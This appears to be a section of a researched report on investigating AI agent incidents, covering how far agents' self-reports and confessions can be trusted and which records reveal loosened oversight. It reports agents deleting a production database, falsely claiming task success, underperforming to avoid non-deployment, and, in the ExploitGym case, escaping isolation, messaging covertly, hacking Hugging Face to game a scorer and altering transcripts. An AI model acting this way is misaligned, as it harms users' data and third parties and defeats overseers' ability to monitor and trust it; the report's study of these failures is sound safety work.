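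Ratings may have dropped partly because models used the tool when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway, since its description told them to use it when they noticed strain. But that would not explain why ratings also stayed lower over the whole session in runs with the tool. Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were false or accurately reflected some internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, they were a poor guide to how the task was going. An agent's claim to have panicked may likewise come more from the user's alarmed message than from anything that happened before the deletion.

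Some companies use a second model to explain what an agent is doing. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached such explainers to a program that followed German electricity demand and adjusted generation. They collected 20 cases per explainer in which the program had moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own calculations favoured the opposite. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini in 19. The explainers usually cited the correct figures but presented the mistake as sensible, for example as caution about costs or an attempt to smooth demand.

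These rates of 80% to 95% are imprecise because they come from only 20 cases. A result of 16 out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The models are fairly old, and the team's logs don't record how it selected the cases. The team asked why the program had chosen its action, which implies that the program had a good reason, and didn't try asking whether the action made sense. The model explaining an action was never the agent that took it, so the experiment can't show how well an agent knows its own reasons. It does show that a model can easily produce a convincing justification for a wrong action.

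The same team fed the program false demand readings over ten time steps. None of the 30 explanations from that period flagged a problem, although the error may have been too small for any reasonable detector to catch. An explainer that receives only the program's incorrect information can describe it accurately and still mislead the operator.

Models can criticize their own reasoning as fluently as they justify it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 years old. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its guesses. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet when it had no information about where the answers came from, it reported 88%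 confidence and matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing.

DeepSeek may have criticised itself more because it had more mistakes to explain. But GPT-4o did almost as badly, at 25%, and used self-critical words in only 2 of 114 explanations, so the amount of self-criticism seems to depend on a model's style as well as its record. DeepSeek may have been right that it had stereotyped the writers, but its readiness to admit this was not a sign of good judgement on the same task in other sessions. The evidence is limited to three short texts and a count of words, and the contrast depends mostly on one model.

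An agent's most basic self-report is whether it did the job. In *MCAIR* (October 2026), Xu, Song and colleagues gave agents some tasks that they could not complete as instructed, for instance because a file was missing, and compared each agent's final report with its transcript. They counted an agent as faithful if it admitted failure or disclosed that it had used a substitute source, but not if it guessed the file's contents and reported success.

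The finished dataset contains 3,210 runs by three small open models, and 940 of them (29%) end in a false claim of success. This share doesn't estimate how often agents make such claims, because the team deliberately collected extra runs to balance the two kinds of run. The team also trained a simple classifier on the agents' activations, and it detected false reports somewhat better than a language model that judged the runs. When the classifier signalled a risk, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against its own history. This reduced false reports by about 41% on average, so the information needed for a correct report was often already in the transcript.

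### Evidence that models can report internal states

Experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggest that models sometimes do more than make up plausible stories about themselves. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the activations that a model produced in response to a concept and later added them to its activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one.

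In one trial, after a pattern taken from text in capital letters was injected into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so they couldn't have inferred the injection from their own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one.

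These figures make a positive report strong evidence of an injection and a negative report weak evidence against one. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 3%, about the highest plausible rate after 100 clean trials, a positive report would be nearly seven times as likely with an injection as without one (0.20 / 0.03). But the model reports nothing in about 80% of trials with an injection and in nearly all trials without one, so a negative report changes the odds of an injection very little.

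Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection, which one can apply to the PocketOS agent's statement "I guessed":

- **Accuracy:** the statement has to be true.
- **Grounding:** it has to depend on the state it describes, so that the agent would have written something else if it had been certain.
- **Internality:** the agent must not have inferred it by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has to register that it is guessing before it puts this into words.

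The experiments test the last condition only indirectly. The published PocketOS confession does not show that "I guessed" meets the second or third condition, though the statement could still be true.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles studies of choice blindness. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if the researchers also added the concept of bread to its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model drew on its earlier activations and not only on the text. It also shows that a model can claim an intention that somebody else put there, though it is unclear whether such a claim can be called sincere.

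Models' ability to notice injected concepts is unreliable and depends heavily on the question. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the model added unverifiable details, such as saying that the thought felt "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that it may have made these up. A user who asks an agent why it deleted a table may get similar details in response to an ordinary question, and has no injected concept to check them against.

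Critics have suggested simpler explanations for such results. An injection might merely make a model more inclined to answer yes, or the model might notice that something is abnormal without knowing what. Lindsey tested the first possibility with unrelated questions whose answer was normally no, and found no increase in yes answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or at none, and the model had to say where, if anywhere. Only its first word counted, so it couldn't use its own answer as a clue.

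Three open models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for random guessing. These rates are not typical, because the team had selected concepts on which the models did well in earlier trials. The models also raised false alarms. LLaMA correctly reported no injection in only 63% of the trials without one, and in only 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

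The study also found two groups of components involved in these reports. One group, which the team calls gate heads, affects whether the model reports any change. The other, later in the network, affects which place it names. When the team reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to report no change, even though the later components still carried information about the place. A model can therefore contain information about its internal state and still report that nothing happened.

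Injected concepts are artificial, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that a model accurately reported preferences it had learned. They trained the model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences over five features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training never stated the preferences. In a separate session, where the model couldn't see its earlier choices, they asked it how much each feature mattered to a character.

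Early in training, a model with 32 billion parameters already chose well, but its descriptions of its preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with the preferences behind its choices. Later in training the correlation reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Accurate self-report can therefore emerge without being a goal of training, but two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ended up with descriptions that tended to contradict their choices.

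The team also compared which parts of the trained components mattered for choosing and for describing. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the overlap was 0.34 in models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in the others. This is some evidence that the accurate descriptions drew on the same information as the choices. But describing learned preferences about washing machines is quite different from explaining why an agent issued one command during a long session.

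### Correct reports with the wrong cause

A model's report about itself can be correct without depending on the state it describes, which researchers call causal bypass. Suppose a vendor trains an agent to write "I acted too hastily" whenever a user complains about a deletion. If most such deletions are hasty, the statement will usually be correct. But the agent would write the same thing after a careful deletion that the user later regretted, so an investigator can't use the statement to tell hasty deletions from careful ones.

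Tang, Kim and colleagues showed in October 2026 that ordinary training can produce this problem (*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*). They trained models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active one neuron was while the model read a given word. A neuron is a small unit in a language model whose activity is a number, so the team could check every report exactly.

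Researchers tested each trained model in two ways. First they asked about the neuron's natural activity on new text, and most models did well. Then they replaced the neuron's value with another number while keeping the text the same. A model that read the neuron would report the new number, but in many cases the reports matched it no better than chance, especially for neurons in later layers. These models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's usual activity from the text, which the first test alone could not distinguish from introspection.

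To fix this, the researchers also made such replacements during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replaced value. This considerably improved results on the second test without worsening them on the first, and it helped most on text unlike the training data. But a model trained to report on some neurons or layers couldn't report on others. The quantities were also far simpler than a reason for deleting a database. Such a reason may not be located in any single place in a model where researchers could change it.

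This makes it risky to judge a vendor's claims about self-explaining agents by how often the explanations are right. A model could be right most of the time by learning what usually causes failures, and still miss the unusual cause of a particular incident.

Translating a model's activations directly into English, instead of asking the model to explain itself, can also produce inaccurate explanations. In one such method, the natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model turns the activations into a short description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from it. The description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does.

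They acknowledge that the method has produced useful leads. In one case, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The description indicated that the model was relying on a stored answer, and a separate analysis of its computations confirmed this. That confirmation required access to the model's internals, which someone who only uses a commercial agent doesn't have.

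### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more honest by rewarding honesty directly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model completes its task and then writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions and standards the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that admits to cheating on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

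The team expects training to produce honest confessions because admitting to cheating is usually easier than solving the task. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will then favour the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the confession's grader half the time. But if the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick, that grader may accept the admission nearly every time, so training will favour admitting it.

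One experiment deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write prose that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the grader got worse at spotting failures in the answers during training. The accuracy of the confessions still rose, eventually approaching 100%. In one example, the model confessed that its first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

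The team also found that models are more likely to leave a failure out of the confession if they were confused than if they misbehaved on purpose. This makes sense, because a model can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. Many agent incidents seem to involve such mistakes. By its own account, the PocketOS agent assumed that its command would affect only the test environment. It might have reported that it had followed every instruction if asked for a confession before anyone discovered the damage.

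A model can also confess to an act without giving its motive. In one test, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because its instructions said it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Confessions seemed to do worse on this test after confession training than before it. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

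Unconfessed failures can be measured as a share of all answers or as a share of failures. If a model breaks an instruction in 10 of 100 answers and does not admit it in 4 of those 10, the shares are 4% and 40%. Someone who wants to know whether a missing admission means that nothing went wrong needs both figures. OpenAI's team therefore separates answers with bad behaviour from those without. Training made little difference to answers without bad behaviour, because models rarely confessed falsely even before training. When models had broken an instruction, training made them much more likely to admit it, though the size of the improvement varied between tests.

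The team also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. These tests measure much the same thing as Eftekharizadeh's, and the team notes that they are poorly suited to confessions because being influenced by a hint isn't necessarily wrongdoing. The most important caveat is that a model may confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they "did not know to ask for".

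The company that developed the method reported all this in a post that its authors call informal and speculative. They suggest that a model may have more information about its own work than an outside monitor does, because the activations from the original run are still available to it while it confesses. They haven't yet tested whether models confess more accurately to their own transcripts than to those of other models, which would help show whether an agent's account of its own actions is more reliable than an outsider's.

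### One run compared with months of decisions

Researchers in these experiments ask about something the model has just written or done, a state they have just created in it, or a preference they trained into it. Someone looking for prior loosening wants to know what people decided over several months. Better introspection wouldn't reveal those decisions, because they were never states of the model.

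Suppose one team required approval for every command until April and then dropped the requirement, while another team never had it. If both start a session on 20 May with identical instructions, settings and files, the model receives the same text in both cases, so even perfectly accurate reports of its own states couldn't show which history a team had.

Experiments can also be repeated in ways that a real incident can't. Eftekharizadeh could ask each question with and without the expert's opinion, and Nisbett and Wilson could compare shoppers. A team that has lost a database table has only one run to examine. Replaying that run in a harmless copy, much as the Hacker News reader proposed, might show whether an approval prompt would have stopped the command, but not whether the team had used those prompts before or, if so, why it stopped using them.

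## Which records could confirm or refute a history of loosening

To find out whether a team once used approval prompts and why it stopped, investigators need records made at the time. Most start with less, usually a post or a company's statement. They can still work out how much that account should change their minds and how much more they would learn from a dated record.

### How much one account is worth

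The calculation rests on one rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 40% of incidents of a certain kind have a history of loosening. Accounts mention loosening in 70% of the cases where it happened and in 30% of those where it didn't. Before the investigator reads an account, the odds of loosening (the prior odds) are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio of a mention is 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the investigator reads a mention (the posterior odds), which are 1.56, or a probability of about 61%.

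If the account doesn't mention loosening, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and the probability that loosening occurred falls from 40% to about 22%. Silence is therefore evidence against loosening, but it is weaker evidence when the writer had another purpose. Crane's post about PocketOS, for example, was written to pressure a vendor. If people writing for that purpose mention their own loosening in 20% of the cases where it happened and in 10% of the others, their silence lowers the probability only from 40% to about 37%.

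Suppose a news site repeats a post that mentioned loosening. If the reporter had reached the same conclusion independently, with the same 70% and 30% rates, the probability of loosening would rise from 61% to 78%. But if she copies the post nine times out of ten and checks for herself only once, her article will mention loosening in 97% of the cases where it happened (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) and in 93% of those where it didn't (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, and the probability rises from 61% to 62%.

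A good settings log is much stronger evidence than either account. Suppose investigators find a relevant entry in 90% of cases with loosening, and mistake a routine change for one in 2% of cases without. Finding an entry then raises the probability of loosening from 40% to about 97%, and finding none in a complete log lowers it to about 6%. But the log has to go back far enough. If the software keeps only 30 days of history, the log can't show whether somebody switched off a prompt two months ago.

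### Records to look for

| Record | What would suggest loosening | What would suggest another history | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated changes to permissions and approval settings | Several relaxations, each after a quiet stretch | The same settings since the first day, or one change just before the incident | Many settings files hold only the current value |
| Version history of instruction files | Someone deletes "ask before touching the database" after weeks without trouble | The rule never existed, or was still there on the day | An agent can ignore a written rule |
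| Credential creation dates | The team issues more powerful credentials to the agent over time | The credential is older than the agent, or dates from the same week as the incident | The agent may have gained access to the credential later |
| Approval response times | The user spends less and less time on the same kind of command | Answers were equally quick in the first week | Experience also makes people quicker |
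| Earlier near misses | The team saw a warning and then relaxed a control | The team tightened something after each one | Most near misses leave no record |
| Messages from before the incident | Someone gives good results as the reason for a relaxation | Someone gives a deadline as the reason | People seldom write down their reasons |

Approval response times can reveal a loosening that involved no change of settings, but they are easy to misread. A developer who took 12 seconds over each prompt in January and two seconds in April may have stopped reading them, or may have been approving a harmless test command they had already seen many times. The investigator should therefore compare similar commands, such as those that change a database. Attention can also fade within a single day, as it seemed to among Anthropic's paid testers. Comparing the first ten prompts of each session would help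 separate this daily fatigue from a change over several months.

Records of settings and credentials can show the order of events, but only messages or notes are likely to show that earlier success persuaded anyone to loosen controls.

The investigator also needs to copy out every change, including the tightenings, and should choose the period to examine before reading the records, as the two stories about the online shop showed.

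### What PocketOS's records could show

Crane's post contains almost none of these records, not even the history of the token the agent used to delete PocketOS's database. The table shows what different findings would mean.

| Record | Would support drift | Would support an original weakness | Would support a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and file | The team gave the agent access to more folders after quiet weeks, and one held the token | The agent could read the token from its first day | Somebody created the token or moved the file that week |
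| Approval settings in Cursor | The team dropped prompts one by one as runs went well | Nobody ever changed the settings | An update altered what the agent could do without approval |
| Staging and live storage | The two were separate until the team merged them after months without trouble | They had always shared a volume | Somebody merged them a few days earlier |
| Separate backups | The team made them weekly until January, then decided it didn't need them | The team had only ever made them now and then | The backup program broke and nobody noticed |
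| Messages | "It's been fine for weeks, let it run" | "We never set that up" | "The new version behaves differently" |

Railway should be able to look up the token's creation date quickly. If somebody created the token on 22 April, the months before that matter much less. If the token is older than the agent, the investigator still needs to know when the agent could first read the file.

The approval settings may be harder to interpret because Crane later wrote that the agent was in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to be read-only. If an April update broke that restriction, the change was sudden. If the bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 was still there, the weakness was months old and PocketOS may not have relaxed anything.

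The most likely finding is a mixture of original weaknesses and later loosening. According to Railway, its API had always deleted volumes immediately, so that weakness was there from the start. The PocketOS team could also have loosened its approvals in the same months. An investigator who found both would have to ask whether the deletion could have happened without each one.

### An investigation with unusual access

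In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which agents exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. No outsider has had comparable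 access to evidence about Lemkin's, Yue's, Grigorev's or Crane's incident.

Even with such access, it matters how the transcripts are selected. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how common the behaviour was. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a more inclusive set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of which the team already had. The team then tried to find who had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

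METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. It checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR also found that agents had altered some of the transcripts, which is a good reason to store such records where an agent can't change them.

Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", according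 to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness about these pressures helps readers judge those conclusions but does not remove the pressures.

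### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI (2026), whose models carried out the attack, published the first public explanation of it on 21 July. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Fortune (2026) repeated this account the same day, reporting that, according to OpenAI, the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face kept the solutions. OpenAI's post says only that they inferred it "potentially" hosted them. A week later, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also described the goal as stealing test solutions.

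The two news reports add little to OpenAI's account of the motive, so they hardly count as separate accounts. The report by Hugging Face, the victim, wasn't fully independent either, since Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI had contributed to it.

METR's investigators reached a different view based on the agents' reasoning. They had an AI classify 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their work, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

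The first explanation had some basis. When the classifier could assign several motives to each agent, 97 of the 100 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The two accounts therefore differ mostly on which motive came first, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR also had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI still wrote in its August technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

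To prevent similar incidents, OpenAI should guard the answers better if the agents wanted them. But if the agents were trying to get round a scorer because their tasks were impossible, removing those tasks might help more. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

The agents wrote this reasoning before anyone had discovered the attack, so it is better evidence than a confession. It may still leave out what influenced them, as the models' reasoning did in Turpin's study.

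### The months that METR could not examine

METR's investigation couldn't test whether OpenAI had loosened its controls earlier, for example in April. The team read 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern.

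OpenAI's technical report does cover earlier events. METR's team didn't see it before publication and didn't verify its claims. The main dates are:

- **8 May:** An agent in training tries to get around its lack of internet access and fails.
- **13 May:** Agents begin to find and answer one another's notes on an internal system. They use a shared login that OpenAI had given them by design.
- **Around 26 May:** An internal team notices an agent using this message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.
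- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop it.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by agents makes the internal system crash. Staff investigate and find that somebody has gained administrator-level control of it.
- **5–6 July:** OpenAI withdraws the shared login from new work and restricts what agents can do on the system.
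- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resume.

The published dates contain no clear example of prior loosening, though OpenAI may have left one out. The closest candidate is probably 27 June, when staff saw a warning and let the run continue, much as NASA kept flying with eroded O-rings. But that would be loosening only if OpenAI had previously stopped runs in such cases. The shared login looks like a weakness that was there from the start, and the changes of 5 and 6 July tightened controls.

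OpenAI now concedes that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but it chose them after it knew about the attack. A fair review of the decision on 27 June would need all the alerts from that period, including those that led to no incident, and the notes of the staff who handled them. If staff had stopped nine out of ten flagged runs in March but only two out of ten in June, that would be strong evidence of loosening, whereas if they had never stopped any, the practice was weak from the start.

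The Indian Express writes that the agents went on hacking for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing", which would lead readers to conclude that OpenAI needed better monitoring. By OpenAI's account, however, some staff noticed part of the activity in May and June, although the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. That account raises the question of what happened to the warnings the company already had.

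Some of the missing evidence probably still exists. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline on 5 July. METR saw only one transcript from before the changeover.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. This access would help investigators explain how the models learned their behavior. They would also need the company's records of alerts, settings and approvals to find out whether people had loosened their oversight.

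### Studies that don't start from a known failure

Better records help with a single case, but anyone who reads them after an incident still knows how it ended. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by designing the comparison differently.

Researchers could enrol deployments before anything has gone wrong, record each settings change on the day it happens, and wait to see which deployments fail. This avoids relying on memory and keeps the deployments that never fail in the data. But serious failures are rare, so the study would have to be large. Suppose that within six months, 0.5% of deployments with unchanged settings lose data, compared with 1% of those with relaxed settings. If 40% of 10,000 deployments had relaxed settings, researchers could expect 40 failures among them and 30 among the rest. The estimated risk with relaxed settings would then be 1.2 to 3.2 times as high (95%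 confidence interval). With 1,000 deployments, they could expect four failures and three, and the interval would run from about 0.45 to 8.9, too wide to show whether relaxed settings raise the risk.

Researchers would also have to count the months spent under each setting, so that a single deployment could contribute four strict months and two relaxed ones. Labelling whole deployments as "relaxed" or "unchanged" would make relaxing look safer than it is. A deployment that fails in its first week would probably be labelled "unchanged" because there was little time to relax its settings, whereas one relaxed in the fifth month must already have run for four months without failing.

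It takes less work to match each failed deployment with one that was still running without trouble on the same date, with the same product, a similar length of use and similar work. Researchers then extract both settings histories for the same period, preferably without knowing which deployment failed. Suppose they compare 100 pairs. In 55 pairs, either both deployments had loosened their settings or neither had, so these pairs don't help to estimate the effect of loosening. In 30 pairs only the failed deployment had loosened its settings, and in 15 only the other one had. The ratio of 30 to 15 suggests that loosening roughly doubles the odds of failure.

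Whether to match systems on the number of actions their agents took is a difficult choice. If researchers don't, they may blame relaxed settings for the effects of heavier use. But relaxed settings may be the reason an agent took more actions, in which case matching would hide part of the harm. Researchers could report the result both ways. They would also need to find the failures in vendors' logs, because press reports would bring back the bias in which incidents get published. Kumar and colleagues note that their registry has no matched systems, so it can't support such a comparison on its own.

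Neither design fully separates the effect of a setting from the effect of the kind of person who chooses it. A vendor could separate the two better by randomly assigning default settings to consenting customers, at least for work where they have good backups.

Where a study needs human judgement, reviewers can assess each run without knowing how it ended. To check that the endings were hidden, the organisers can include equal numbers of runs that ended well and badly, and ask reviewers to guess how each one ended. If the reviewers are right much more than half the time, something in the material revealed the endings. This method would not work for the attack on Hugging Face, because any qualified reviewer would recognise it.

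Near misses need a different arrangement, because the people who know about them have to come forward. In American aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA also combines several reports of the same event into one. A similar service for AI agents could collect reports from developers who refused a destructive command just in time, or who approved one but had a backup.

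Such a service would be good at finding new kinds of failure, but reporting would remain voluntary. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he wants reporting of AI incidents and containment failures to be mandatory. That could reveal more serious cases, but people who expect punishment may write down less. A law would probably work best if it also protected those who report.

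### Privacy and other costs

The most revealing records, such as approval response times, are also the most intrusive, because they show, second by second, how closely an employee pays attention. A manager could use these times in a performance review, and staff who knew this might learn to wait five seconds before clicking "yes", which would make the times unreliable as evidence. People in a study may also leave their approval prompts switched on because they know they are being watched.

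Transcripts expose people who never agreed to take part. Those from Yue's inbox would contain messages from everyone who had written to her, and a company's transcripts may include customers' details and passwords. Transcripts are also expensive to analyse. METR used $400,000 worth of computing to analyse roughly one week of activity, and the agents doing the analysis still made serious mistakes.

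A much smaller record would be enough for many questions about loosening. It could contain the date of each change, the old and new settings and, if the user wishes, a one-line reason. It needn't include commands, messages or response times. An outside body could hold the records and publish only totals, so that employers couldn't use them to discipline individuals.

For the online shop, this log would have had four entries by 20 May, three for the actions the team let the agent take without asking and one for the block on its delete command. The log would have missed the second check on database changes and the password that let the agent reach the live database, unless the team had also recorded changes to its review rules and passwords.
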